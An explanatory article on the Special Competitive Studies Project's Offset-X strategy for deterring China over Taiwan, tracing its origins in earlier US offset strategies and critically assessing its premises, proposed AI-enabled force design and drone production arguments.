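# Offset-X: the Special Competitive Studies Project's plan to deter China with AI and autonomous weapons

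## What Offset-X is and where it came from

Offset-X is a proposed US military strategy to deter China from starting a war over Taiwan. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit think tank in Washington, has developed it in a series of publications since 2022. The main one is *Offset-X*, by Lynch, Lee and colleagues, published in May 2023.

Lynch and colleagues warn that, for the first time in decades, the United States could lose a conventional (non-nuclear) war. They want the military to change what it buys and how it organises itself. Forces would scatter into smaller units that can make their own decisions. People would work alongside AI and autonomous machines, many of them cheap enough to lose, and programmers would update military software faster than an opponent could. They hope that Chinese leaders looking at such a force between 2025 and 2030 would conclude that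 an invasion would fail or not be worth it. Offset-X is addressed to the armed services, the combatant commands (the headquarters that would run a war) and the civilians who oversee both.

### The people behind it

SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress set up the commission to advise it and the president, and the commission finished that work in October 2021, according to OODA Loop's *A Proactive National Technology Strategy in the Great Power Competition with China* (2022). The commission's chairman, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, established SCSP the same year, with Schmidt as chairman and Bajraktari as chief executive. Unlike the commission, SCSP had private funding. Ignatius reported in a September 2022 newspaper column, *What If the United States Loses the AI Race Against China?*,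 that Schmidt had paid for SCSP's first report.

Many of the advisers are former officials. The board includes Michèle Flournoy, who ran Pentagon policy under President Obama; Mac Thornberry, a Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee; and Nadia Schadlow, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. The senior advisers include two retired generals, Jack Shanahan and Michael Groen, who each led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

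Robert Work is the board member who matters most to the origins of Offset-X. He served 27 years as a Marine officer, wrote about military technology at a think tank, became under secretary of the navy in 2009, and from May 2014 to July 2017 was deputy secretary of defence, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian. His aides Ylli Bajraktari and Greg Grant helped him plan his main project there, according to *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a RAND Corporation study for the US military's joint history office. Grant later became one of the seven authors of the May 2023 report. Schmidt joined this circle in 2016, when he headed the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon on technology. He and Work recall in The Atlantic's *How to Stop the Next World War* (2022) that they met in a Pentagon conference room and found they already agreed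 that the United States risked a catastrophic defeat if it failed to adapt.

### Three earlier offsets

Bajraktari told Manea (2025), in *CSDS-SWJ Strategy Debriefs • 10/2025*, that an offset strategy is a deliberate, long-term effort to counteract an enemy's advantage, usually in numbers or geography, by using a different kind of strength instead of competing ship for ship and tank for tank. *The Next Offset* (2025), a chapter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, adds that an offset should be affordable and should join technology to an operational concept, an account of how forces would fight. SCSP places Offset-X in a line of three such efforts.

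The first offset strategy was meant to make up for a shortage of troops. In the early 1950s, the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many ground forces in Europe as the United States and its allies. President Eisenhower thought that matching them would weaken the US economy, so his administration relied on nuclear weapons instead, a policy called the New Look. The United States threatened to respond even to a conventional invasion with nuclear strikes, including strikes on Soviet troops inside West Germany. The threat became less credible as the Soviet Union built a nuclear arsenal that could survive an attack, because few people could then believe that the United States would start a nuclear war over anything less than a major assault.

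By the 1970s Moscow had nuclear parity and a three-to-one conventional advantage in central Europe. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, and William Perry, his head of research, looked for a conventional answer. Soviet plans depended on second and third waves of troops following the first through any gap. Perry wanted to "see deep" and "shoot deep", which meant finding those later waves 30 to 50 kilometres behind the front and hitting them there. This required sensors, fast data links and precision weapons that worked as one system. Stealth aircraft such as the F-117 came out of the same effort, and the army's Air-Land Battle doctrine set out how to fight this way. CSIS quotes the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, telling his Warsaw Pact colleagues that the military balance was "at the moment not in our favor".

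This history simplifies what happened. Gentile and colleagues note that nobody in the Eisenhower years spoke of a "First Offset". Brown and Perry did talk of offsetting Soviet numbers, but the numbered series came mostly from Work and his circle, who used it to win support for a third. Work took the idea from a talk he watched on YouTube in 2014 by Paul Kaminski, a veteran of the stealth programme. The Warsaw Pact never invaded Western Europe, so nobody can show that the precision weapons of the 1980s would have stopped it. The precedents show that the United States twice chose technology over numbers and that no war followed in Europe, but they are weaker evidence that the technology was the reason.

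Work's own effort, the Third Offset, began in 2014 because China and Russia had acquired the tools of the second offset, guided missiles and the networks of sensors and communications that direct them. They could now threaten the bases, ports and aircraft carriers from which US forces fight overseas. Military planners call this anti-access/area denial. Work believed that AI and autonomous machines would restore the US lead if the services also found new ways to use them. Chuck Hagel, then defence secretary, announced the initiative on 15 November 2014, and Work chaired a panel of senior officials to drive it. The results were modest, partly because Work preferred small successes that would win over the services. One office turned an existing anti-aircraft missile, the SM-6, into a weapon against ships. Another project, Maven, applied machine learning to the large volume of data reaching intelligence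 analysts.

The Third Offset faded out without a formal decision to end it. Jim Mattis, who became defence secretary in January 2017, accepted much of the thinking but dropped the label. Work left that July. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired the panel once, and it last met in the summer of 2018. By then the 2018 National Defense Strategy had adopted Work's central claim, that competition with China and Russia had replaced terrorism as the main concern of US security policy. Gentile and colleagues therefore conclude that the effort succeeded in changing minds, but they leave open whether it offset any Chinese or Russian capability. They caution that they relied heavily on interviews with participants, including Work, Grant and Bajraktari.

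CSIS is more skeptical, arguing that "there was no actual offset" because China had few advantages to offset in 2014. The United States spent $647.8 billion on defence that year and China spent $182.1 billion. On this account, Work's project was about a decade early. The criticism does not apply to Offset-X, because CSIS says in the same chapter that China now has advantages in mass and scale and that the United States needs a new offset against it.

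Bajraktari treats Offset-X and the Third Offset as one project. He told Manea that Offset-X should put the Third Offset into practice, quickly and at scale, rather than search for the next technological revolution, because AI, autonomy and human-machine teaming are still the technologies that matter. On that reading, Offset-X largely continues, from outside the government, the programme that Work's team left unfinished.

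### A competitive strategy, and the "X"

SCSP calls Offset-X a "competitive strategy", a term with a Cold War history. In 1972 Andrew Marshall, who later ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for decades, proposed that the United States choose military investments partly for their power to "induce Soviet costs to rise". A competitive strategy aims at an advantage that lasts for decades rather than victory in one particular war. It steers the rival into spending money where the rival is weak or where the money buys little. The same reasoning applies to China, whose armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have spent heavily on missiles that can hit large US bases and ships. If US forces disperse and harden themselves, those missiles lose part of their value, and China has to pay for something else.

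Such a strategy also needs strengths that the rival cannot easily copy. *The Future of Conflict and the New Requirements of Defense*, the Special Competitive Studies Project's report of October 2022, lists several US strengths: long experience of combining land, sea and air forces, junior officers who are free to improvise, a worldwide supply system, and many allies, while China has only one formal ally, North Korea. By this reasoning, China might copy a US drone and still be unable to use it as well. The report concedes that the PLA is working on its weaknesses, and that no enemy has seriously contested US supply lines across the oceans since the Second World War. A war with China would test those lines under attack.

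A footnote in the same report explains the name. "Fourth Offset" was the obvious choice, but it might have suggested a complete programme with an end point. SCSP chose "X" to signal that its list of actions was partial and that any success would be "a temporary achievement" in need of revision. In an article for Breaking Defense, a trade publication, SCSP explained that technology now becomes outdated within a few years, and that theft and open publication spread it between states far faster than before. A country therefore has to keep renewing its offset. In the 1980s, by contrast, stealth and precision weapons gave the United States a lead that lasted for decades.

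Offset-X identifies building blocks from which the Pentagon could make "an operational concept, a war plan, an acquisition wish list", or a blueprint for research and development, but says it is none of these itself. James Holmes remarked in 19FortyFive's *Offset-X* (2022) that offset strategies are not strategies in the classic sense. A harder problem is that if an offset needs an operational concept, as CSIS insists, then Offset-X by its own description lacks half of what makes one. Lynch and colleagues offer a partial reply, that the national security establishment already agrees on the broad outline of how to fight for Taiwan but lacks the force to do it.

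### The texts

The name first appeared in September 2022, in the defence chapter of *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, the Special Competitive Studies Project's first report, which followed meetings with more than 225 experts. The October 2022 report then set out in full how war was changing, how the PLA planned to win, and the ten initiatives that make up the strategy. SCSP wanted Offset-X to frame the next National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law in which Congress sets defence policy, and asked Congress and the Pentagon to act on its recommendations from the 2024 budget onwards. Work and Schmidt made the case to general readers in The Atlantic on 5 December 2022.

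Those texts explain why the strategy is needed and what it is. The May 2023 report explains how to carry it out, in five parts. The first two describe the threat and the objectives that US forces should pursue against it, and the third summarizes the strategy. The fourth goes through the functions of a military in wartime, from command and intelligence to supply, and proposes equipment for each that already exists or is in development. The fifth describes the force that the United States should build in the longer run. The last two parts are separate because force design, the work of deciding what a military should look like, takes 5 to 15 years to have an effect, while the report warns of a possible crisis by 2027. Forces designed long before would have to fight any war that soon, so the fourth part proposes equipment they could adopt in the meantime.

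Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues (2025) revised the plan in September 2025 in *Offset-X Evolved*, which shares only two authors with the 2023 report. It opens with a fictional war over Taiwan in 2027, which the United States loses. It describes relations with China as "confrontation", where the 2023 report described competition, and groups the technologies into a triad of sensing, AI and autonomy.

Lyons and colleagues also defend the choice of an offset against three alternatives, at greater length than the earlier texts did. "Hyperpower", the ability to beat every plausible combination of enemies at once, ended as China rose. They judge "overmatch", the ability to overpower any single enemy, to be out of reach too. Restraint, a partial withdrawal from commitments abroad, would in their view invite aggression and leave gaps for rivals to fill. That leaves an offset as the option the country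 can sustain without giving up its global role. This aim is more modest than the one stated in 2022, which was military-technological superiority "over all potential adversaries". Three years later, they reject the pursuit of "presently unrealistic supremacy", though elsewhere in the same document they still write of maintaining US superiority.

All three SCSP defence reports include the same notice that SCSP staff wrote the text and that it is not a consensus document of the experts who helped. More than 150 people advised on the 2023 version, and being named in it does not mean they endorse its recommendations. Work and Schmidt, however, have argued for Offset-X in public under their own names.

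## Why the report thought deterrence of China was failing

Deterrence works as long as an opponent expects an attack to fail or to bring losses that outweigh the gains. In 2023 Lynch and colleagues argued that Chinese leaders might soon stop expecting either outcome from a war over Taiwan. They saw a "deterrence credibility gap", or deterrence gap, opening between about 2025 and 2030. China had spent years designing its forces to beat the United States, and the Pentagon had been slow to design forces to counter China's. A newly designed force takes at least five years to field, so Chinese leaders might decide that they could win before the new American force was ready. SCSP's argument that this gap was opening, made in 2023 and revised in 2025, has four premises.

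### 1. China wants to be able to take Taiwan by 2027

Lynch and colleagues took the date from the Pentagon's 2022 report on the PLA. China meant to finish a round of military modernisation by 2027, the centenary of the PLA's founding, and could then take Taiwan by force if it chose to. The year was already prominent in Washington's thinking about China. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then head of US Indo-Pacific Command, had warned that China could move on the island within the decade. According to Fox News, people came to call this period the "Davidson Window".

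The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, published in December 2025, dealt mainly with China's ability to invade Taiwan rather than its intention to do so. It found that the PLA was making steady progress towards being able, by 2027, to win a decisive victory over Taiwan, counterbalance the United States in nuclear and other strategic weapons, and deter and control other countries in the region. China was refining several ways to take Taiwan by force, including an invasion by sea, a campaign of strikes and possibly a blockade, and had rehearsed parts of them in 2024. The Pentagon also noted that the Chinese government had left "peaceful" unification out of its annual work report in March 2025, but interpreted this as part of a campaign of pressure on Taiwan.

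Three months later, the US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification, which they would prefer to achieve without force (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2026). The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) pointed out that the agencies did not explain their reasoning and that President Trump was softening his tone towards China at the time, so the judgement deserves some caution. It is still compatible with the Pentagon's finding, because a government can tell its army to be ready by a certain date without having decided to use it.

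The agencies also judged that Chinese officials recognise that an invasion by sea would be extremely challenging and carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened. This is stronger evidence against a deterrence gap. If the judgement is right, deterrence was working in March 2026, more than a year into the supposed window. Lynch and colleagues could reply that China's doubts depend on US intervention, and that they feared China would come to discount it. That is a fair reply, but 2027 would then be a deadline for US planners and no longer a forecast of war.

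Analysts also disagree about whether a PLA invasion could succeed. *Assessing Chinese maritime power* (2024), from Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, listed undersea warfare, aerial refuelling and the shipping needed to land troops as weak points, and concluded that China lacked the means to succeed. War on the Rocks' *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (2026) answered such arguments by citing preparations such as civilian ferries modified to launch amphibious vehicles, equipment for unloading without a port, and dozens of hardened air bases.

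The military balance is shifting towards China. The United States is still ahead, but the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, now finds the gap at its smallest since 2018 (Ng, 2026, *China closes military gap with US, reshaping balance of power in Asia*). China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does, according to a Washington consultancy cited in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. But a narrower gap does not by itself persuade Chinese leaders that they would win. Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won't undercut deterrence of China* argues that US munitions shortages need fixing quickly but are highly unlikely to cause a great-power war.

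### 2. The PLA has a workable plan for winning

Lynch and colleagues call this plan China's theory of victory, its account of how its actions would win a war. They write that the PLA spent three decades studying how the United States fights and concluded that US strength lay in the networks that connect its forces. For example, before US forces can sink a ship, a satellite or drone has to find it, a commander has to receive the report and choose a weapon, and the weapon needs current coordinates. Afterwards, someone has to check whether the weapon hit. The PLA calls this way of fighting "informatized warfare". It plans to counter it with system destruction warfare, which aims to break the links between these steps so that the surviving US ships and aircraft cannot fight together.

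Lynch and colleagues expect such an attack to come in a rough order:

1. The PLA attacks the sensors with which US forces track and locate Chinese units.
2. At the same time or soon after, it attacks the links between US commanders and their forces.
3. It attacks supply, including ports, transport and the digital systems that run them.

Throughout a war over Taiwan, Chinese missiles would threaten US bases and ships, and dense air defences would keep US aircraft at a distance. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States built up its forces in safe areas before it attacked. Near Taiwan, it would have to use decisive force within days, under fire, and before it controlled the air.

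The next stage of the PLA's plans is "intelligentized warfare," which uses AI, big data and autonomous systems. It builds on mechanized warfare, which relies on vehicles, ships and aircraft, and informatized warfare, which adds networks and precision weapons. The PLA hopes the new technologies will let it process more information, decide faster and attack in swarms. It also wants to use them for cognitive warfare, which means influencing what enemy soldiers, leaders and civilians think. It aims to combine mechanized, informatized and intelligentized warfare by 2027.

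Lynch and colleagues cited the Strategic Support Force as evidence that the PLA had already organised itself for system destruction. China created the force in 2015 to bring space, cyber, electronic and psychological operations together, and Lynch and colleagues expected it to paralyse US command. China dissolved it in April 2024, eleven months after their report came out, and divided its work among an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force. Since those forces took over its missions, the change does not mean that China has given up on system destruction, but the Strategic Support Force's short life suggests that Chinese leaders were unhappy with it.

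Outsiders also know less about PLA thinking than the three-stage scheme implies. Lynch and colleagues drew their account of system destruction from a 2018 RAND study. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, warns that authoritative PLA texts are going out of date or disappearing, and that in February 2025 China's internet regulator banned the online publication of undisclosed military information. In his view, how the PLA would use AI and autonomous systems in a campaign is largely unknown. Analysts rely on inference, and reasonable ones reach different conclusions. System destruction appears in PLA writing, but it may or may not be the current war plan.

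It is also unclear whether the PLA could carry it out. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, a CSIS study of PLA readiness, think it could have serious trouble with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding, hitting and assessing targets that nobody planned for in advance. Small units that keep moving require this kind of targeting, because the PLA can't plan strikes on them years ahead as it can for a large air base. This weakness makes China's theory of victory less convincing, but it also supports SCSP's remedy, because dispersed US forces would make the PLA rely more on dynamic targeting.

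### 3. US strengths are hard to copy

Lynch and colleagues describe six US advantages that they expect to last even if China copies the equipment. Four appeared in SCSP's 2022 report: experience with joint operations, initiative among junior ranks, worldwide logistics and alliances. The other two are a long record of innovation and freedom from certain authoritarian practices, such as organising an army to prevent a coup.

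The newest evidence on the PLA mostly supports them. Jones and colleagues interviewed military operators and officials from the United States, Taiwan, Japan, India and elsewhere who had dealt with the PLA directly. They expect the PLA's dual command system, which pairs each commander with a political commissar, to slow decisions and cause confusion in combat. Corruption may have left the PLA with defective weapons and false training records. President Xi Jinping has also purged many of its commanders. In Brookings' *Who holds the advantage?* (2026), an exchange among three analysts, John Culver says the dismissals amount to at least 53% of all three- and four-star officers since 2024.

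Jones and colleagues looked for weaknesses because they thought other studies dwelt too much on Chinese strengths, and they add that the PLA has improved in almost every area. Some of the problems they found would also matter less in a war over Taiwan. Limited airlift and sealift would hamper the PLA in distant seas, but Taiwan is only about 130 kilometres from the mainland at the nearest point.

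US advantages look less secure than they did in 2023. Michael O'Hanlon, another of the three analysts, still thinks US combat experience is a considerable advantage, but he believes defence secretary Pete Hegseth's purges of officers have reduced it somewhat. He also notes that the United States has no experience of fighting an equal either.

Alliances help only if the allies take part. Culver believes the United States probably could not defend Taiwan without full access to bases in Japan, all of which Chinese missiles can reach, and he worries about how far Japan trusts US commitments. Washington got one encouraging sign in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi described a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as a "survival threatening situation" for Japan, a phrase that could provide a legal basis for military action. China cancelled flights and banned Japanese seafood in response, according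 to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

Culver and the third analyst, Bruce Jones, rate the US lead in submarines as the most important advantage, but it is not among SCSP's six. Erickson (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, finds that Chinese analysts also still regard it as a key American strength, though he thinks the margin is under threat. The US has about 50 attack submarines, and almost half are ageing Los Angeles-class boats that the navy will soon retire. Meanwhile, China has opened three large new construction yards. The US lead depends on expensive nuclear submarines, whereas Offset-X emphasises AI, software and cheap machines.

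Lyons and colleagues still put the United States at the forefront of AI. But Jones and colleagues note that China devotes significant resources to AI and other technologies with military uses, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence expects China to speed up its efforts to depend less on the United States for AI and semiconductors. Even a large US lead is of little military use unless the armed forces can adopt new models before China catches up.

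### 4. Technical leads now fade within years

Lyons and colleagues sort technologies by how fast they improve. "Emerging" technologies, such as experimental quantum sensors, are still unproven. "Evolving" ones already work and improve so quickly that a version can be obsolete within months. "Established" ones, such as tanks and older fighter aircraft, improve slowly and at rising cost. Their main example of an evolving technology is drones in Ukraine, where software changes daily and hardware weekly, and volunteers can send improved drones back to the front within 24 to 72 hours.

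This is a problem for the idea of an offset, because an advantage that lasts six months offsets little. China can also pursue an offset strategy, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) argued that it was already doing so against US forces.

SCSP argues that the lasting advantage lies in institutions and how quickly they adapt. Any piece of equipment will soon be out of date, but a military that can change its tools and tactics overnight will keep beating one that takes years to buy anything. In its view, the habits described in 2023, such as initiative among junior ranks, matter because they help a force learn.

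The answer is coherent, but by SCSP's own account the United States is currently slow to adapt. Lyons and colleagues report that over 80% of the Pentagon's drone money goes to research and development, leaving little for buying drones, and that start-ups receive less than 1% of defence procurement. Fast adaptation is therefore an advantage they hope to create. China is also trying to learn quickly. The Department of War says the PLA has moved to build lessons from Ukraine about autonomous platforms into its forces and training.

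Both sides have adapted in Ukraine, and Lyons and colleagues describe a battlefield where massed attacks bring heavy losses and the defender often has the advantage. Learning fast may keep a country from losing without enabling it to win. That could be enough for the United States, since its aim would be to stop China from capturing Taiwan.

The premise holds better for drones and software than for older technologies. If older technologies improve slowly, a lead in them should last longer, and the long US lead in submarines fits that pattern.

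### The Taiwan War of 2027

Lyons and colleagues illustrate these worries with "The Taiwan War of 2027", a fictional short history of a US defeat. For months China surrounds Taiwan with ever larger drills. US forces go on alert but cannot stay on alert, because ships and aircraft need repairs and the United States has other crises to deal with. When China attacks, it uses cyber operations to disrupt infrastructure in East Asia and the continental United States. It fires large numbers of missiles into the strait and at the island, and its drones, satellites and unmanned vessels threaten US submarines and bases that had seemed safe. The United States cannot replace any F-35 fighter, B-21 bomber or Virginia-class submarine it loses while the war lasts.

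The Pentagon has already placed thousands of cheap drones in the region through Replicator, a programme to field such machines quickly, and they disrupt the Chinese landing as intended. But tens of thousands of drones are lost in the first days. The last Replicator drones take off when US factories are only beginning to make replacements. Chinese factories, which already dominate the world drone market, sharply increase production, and China achieves its war aims.

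Lyons and colleagues blame five failings:

- The Pentagon spent too little on fast-improving technology and too much on updated versions of Cold War weapons.
- It experimented too little. Soldiers reported faults, but fixes took weeks to reach them.
- Nobody had the authority to turn new technology into a shared way of fighting. The Joint Staff had no budget to buy weapons, regional commands had to concentrate on being ready at once, and each service prepared for its own kind of war.
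- Washington treated years of Chinese hacking, jamming, disinformation and cable-cutting as separate irritants. When war came, several South-East Asian governments, under Chinese pressure, delayed or refused access to bases and airspace.
- Allies in the region had old equipment and could not connect it to US networks.

The drone episode is a good illustration of how a plan might fail. A stockpile of cheap drones gains a few days, and after that the result depends on what factories can produce. But the scenario cannot establish how likely the defeat is. Lyons and colleagues call it hypothetical but plausible, and it starts from the defeat and works back to causes, most of which correspond to reforms they later recommend.

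In the story, China has an easy war, with no purged commanders, faulty missiles or muddled joint operations, although Jones and colleagues think the PLA could suffer from all of these. Lyons and colleagues also argue elsewhere in the document that sensors now expose large troop movements and that the battlefield favours defenders. They do not explain how an invasion fleet would overcome both problems.

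The story is also hard to reconcile with the strengths that SCSP claimed in 2023. In it, veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan have retired or struggle to adjust. Front-line troops know what needs to change but cannot make it happen, the allies fight separately, and US companies lead in AI but the government fails to use their work. Lyons and colleagues evidently believe these strengths are real but of little use without reform. A more skeptical reader could conclude that the strengths were never as durable as SCSP said.

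A game with players on both sides can also show how each side misreads the other, which a single-author story cannot. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. In the fictional war, China has already decided to attack, and the only mistake is America's failure to see it coming.

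### From competition to confrontation

That picture of China reflects SCSP's shift from describing competition in 2023 to describing confrontation in 2025. Lyons and colleagues describe a scale from competition through confrontation and crisis to open conflict. Competitors at least appear to follow common rules, while a state in confrontation evades them and uses coercion to improve its position. Lyons and colleagues place China at the confrontation level, in an "axis of disruptors" with Russia, Iran and North Korea.

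Part of the change is only in wording, since Lynch and colleagues had already described a persistent conflict with China and Russia short of armed clashes. The newer claims are that the four countries often coordinate their actions and that the United States could lose a war if it keeps treating China as a competitor.

The first of these claims now looks weak. US intelligence agencies concluded in March 2026 that cooperation among the four countries was limited and mostly bilateral, and that talk of "adversary alignment" overstated its depth. The Pentagon promised in December 2025 to deter China "through strength, not confrontation" and to open more channels between the two militaries. But that promise came from an administration that wanted better trade relations, so it is little evidence of how China was behaving. The same Pentagon document, like SCSP, describes near-constant Chinese pressure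 on Taiwan and Chinese hacking of US infrastructure.

The disagreement is mostly about how to respond. If Washington treated each drill, cut cable and cyber intrusion as the start of a war, China would find it harder to launch a surprise attack. But Chinese commanders might then see US precautions as preparations to attack, as the Chinese team did in Swaine's simulation.

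## The force it proposed and how that force was meant to deter

Strategists call it denial when an attacker holds back because it expects to fail, and punishment when it expects to lose more than it would gain. Lynch and colleagues gave the Joint Force five objectives that combine the two:

- Raise the costs of war for China and lower them for the United States and its allies. Heavy enough losses would stop the PLA from taking Taiwan, which is denial. If it took the island anyway, the political and economic damage could still leave China worse off, which is punishment.
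- Invalidate the PLA's investments in missiles and jammers by dispersing forces, hardening bases and fighting on after networks fail. This is denial.
- Make US actions harder to predict. The PLA lacks confidence in its combat leaders, so it plans wars in great detail beforehand. More possible directions of attack would mean more plans and less faith in any of them. This is also denial, though it works on Chinese leaders' expectations more than on their forces.
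- Move risk from people to machines, and from expensive equipment to attritable equipment. Commanders could then order attacks that would otherwise cost too many lives.
- Strengthen power projection, the ability to get forces into the region and keep them supplied. US forces should also be able to sink an invasion fleet from beyond the range of Chinese weapons. This is denial again.

Moving risk to machines deters China indirectly, by supporting the other four objectives. It may also make a US threat to intervene more believable, since Chinese leaders might otherwise expect Washington to stay out for fear of casualties. The emphasis on denial is sensible because both sides can at least estimate whether a Chinese fleet would get across the strait. Whether a threat of punishment would work depends on how much Chinese leaders would sacrifice for Taiwan, which outsiders can only guess.

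### The ten components

To meet these objectives, SCSP proposed ten lines of work:

1. Distributed, network-based operations
2. Human-machine collaboration and human-machine teaming
3. Software advantage
4. Resilience in sensing, communicating, attacking and supplying
5. Operations to get round Chinese censorship
6. Operations against PLA command systems
7. Counter-autonomy, which means defeating or deceiving China's autonomous systems and protecting US ones
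8. Equipment and data that US and allied forces can share
9. Closer cooperation between government, industry, universities, investors and civil society
10. War plans that take account of what factories can produce

When Schmidt and Bajraktari introduced the revision by Lyons and colleagues in 2025, they named the first four as the main recommendations. Those four would also determine what troops could do after a Chinese attack began.

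### A unit that loses contact

Suppose a hundred US troops hold a small island near Taiwan. They have anti-ship missiles, 60 small reconnaissance drones and orders to stop Chinese landing ships. On the first day of the war, the PLA jams their satellite link and destroys their headquarters, in line with its system destruction concept.

In network-based operations, the unit keeps operating instead of waiting for instructions as it would in a strict hierarchy, because its commander already has the authority to decide and it has its own sensors and missiles. Lynch and colleagues stress that this has nothing to do with network-centric warfare, an American idea from the 1990s. Its supporters wanted to link sensors, commanders and weapons through a shared digital network so that a force could act faster than its enemy. A unit that depends on such a network loses much of its strength when the link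 fails. "Network-based" describes who makes the decisions, and a network-based unit should be able to operate with intermittent links. The Special Competitive Studies Project drew this distinction less clearly in its 2022 report, which called the same units "highly-connected".

For local decision-making to work, senior officers have to hand over authority before the war and accept that juniors will make mistakes with it. Units also have to practise, so Lynch and colleagues want large exercises in which communications fail and return, and troops earn rewards for deciding locally and taking risks. Hierarchies are still better at coordinating large groups on complex tasks. Without one, two isolated units might fire all their missiles at the same ship while another sails past.

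The island's commander now has to do work that a headquarters staff used to do. Human-machine collaboration is meant to help the commander think through decisions. Lynch and colleagues point to command software that can run on a single laptop and combine information from many sources. Other tools would suggest courses of action. In human-machine teaming, drones would help with the fighting by searching for ships, acting as decoys and taking the first risks. Both approaches assume that machines are faster, more precise and better at handling large volumes of data, while people are better at judging context.

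There is some evidence for this. According to Lyons and colleagues, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used AI to identify and prioritise targets with about 1% of the usual staff. But a corps is a very large formation, so its results are weak evidence of what a hundred people could do with a laptop and no outside data. The software also has to be simple enough to use under fire, and its information has to be accurate. In 2022 SCSP warned that enemies would attack the interfaces between people and machines to destroy the operators' trust.

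If the PLA learns to jam the drones after a few days, the fix has to be software, because new hardware cannot easily reach the island. Lynch and colleagues cite Starlink as a precedent, since the satellite internet service got past Russian jamming in Ukraine with an upgrade. Military AI usually changes much more slowly, because someone has to collect data, take it back to developers and wait months or years for a new version. Lynch and colleagues would give units simulators and other tools to adapt their machines on the spot, and they say this technology is already in production. They also admit that reliable military software requires deep expertise, which a hundred-person unit may not have. A unit without that expertise would have to receive updates during gaps in the jamming and be sure that the PLA did not send them.

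Resilience means having a second way to do everything. An adaptive radio that loses one satellite switches to another, or to a ship or a drone. In a mesh network, every radio passes on messages for the others, so the PLA cannot silence the group by destroying one of them. But transmitting gives away a unit's position. Lyons and colleagues report that in Ukraine an enemy could detect almost any electronic signal and attack its source within minutes, so the island's troops would have to limit how often they contact neighbouring units.

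The units would also need fuel, food and missiles. Without new missiles, they could watch the Chinese fleet but no longer stop it. Lynch and colleagues suggest stockpiling supplies before a war, delivering more on low-lying uncrewed boats that carry several tons, and 3D-printing spare parts. The plan depends on allied governments allowing the stockpiles and on the boats getting through.

### Drones, factories and missile stocks

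The drones may run out first. Lynch and colleagues cite a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, which found that about 90% of the drones used in combat in Ukraine from February to July 2022 were lost, mainly to electronic countermeasures. Quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, survived about three flights on average, and fixed-wing drones about six.

Daily losses are the number of flights per day divided by the number of flights an average drone survives. If quadcopters survive three flights on average and the island unit makes 20 flights a day, it loses about seven drones a day, and its 60 drones last nine days. A force that makes 3,000 flights a day loses 1,000 drones a day, or about 30,000 a month. The table shows how long the larger force's stock would last under different assumptions.

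| Drones at the start | Flights per drone | Drones built per day | Drones lost per day | Stock lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 days |
| 20,000 | 3 | 0 | 1,000 | 20 days |
| 10,000 | 3 | 500 | 1,000 | 20 days |
| 10,000 | 6 | 0 | 500 | 20 days |
| 10,000 | 6 | 500 | 500 | Indefinitely |

Doubling the stockpile, building 500 drones a day, or doubling a drone's life with software that resists jamming would each keep the force flying ten days longer. Only production that matches losses can keep it flying indefinitely. Production on this scale is possible. Lyons and colleagues estimate that Ukraine produced nearly two million drones in 2024, or about 5,500 a day.

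The Pacific would be harder because forces around Taiwan would often need larger, more expensive aircraft with more range. Small quadcopters suit a land front where the enemy is a few kilometres away. The loss rates are also from 2022, and drones and jamming have kept changing since then. Drones built to crash into their targets can be used only once, so 3,000 such attacks would use up 3,000 aircraft.

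Lyons and colleagues therefore want the Pentagon to adopt a "production mindset" for technologies that improve quickly. It would choose designs that factories can build fast and cheaply, even if they perform less well, and keep spare production capacity for a war instead of a large stockpile of drones that would soon be obsolete. It would still stockpile critical weapons. In 2022, SCSP warned that existing war plans could leave the military out of munitions before a war ended.

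The war with Iran has made that warning more pressing. It severely depleted US stocks of air-defence interceptors and precision-guided weapons, according to *Out of Ammo* (2026), a report by a study group at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Refilling them will take years. The group concludes that submarines, fighters and advanced missiles alone cannot provide enough combat power to defeat an attack on Taiwan within the next two years. It recommends buying "precise mass", its term for drones, sensors and related systems that are cheap enough to use up. Brookings, as noted earlier, doubts that the shortages will lead to war, but the two positions are compatible because low stocks can weaken a US defence without persuading China to attack.

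The case for production over stockpiles depends on how long the war lasts. Lyons and colleagues accept that it might be short and very intense. If the PLA won or lost the landing within a week, drones that left a US factory in the second week would be useless, and even those built sooner would have to cross the Pacific under attack. The Council on Foreign Relations wants mass production to begin now, because starting after a war begins would be too late. The island unit needs a stock large enough for the first days and factories already producing more.

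### Would it deter?

Uncertainty about how the United States would fight can deter China, because a planner who does not know which islands hold missiles has to prepare for missiles on all of them. Uncertainty about when the United States would fight is more dangerous, because in a crisis each side is trying to work out whether the other is about to attack. The two are hard to separate. Units that scatter and stop transmitting are harder to hit, but they also invite the kind of misreading that Swaine's simulation produced. Lynch and colleagues expect a less confident PLA to gather larger forces and spend longer planning, which could delay an attack but also speed up China's military build-up.

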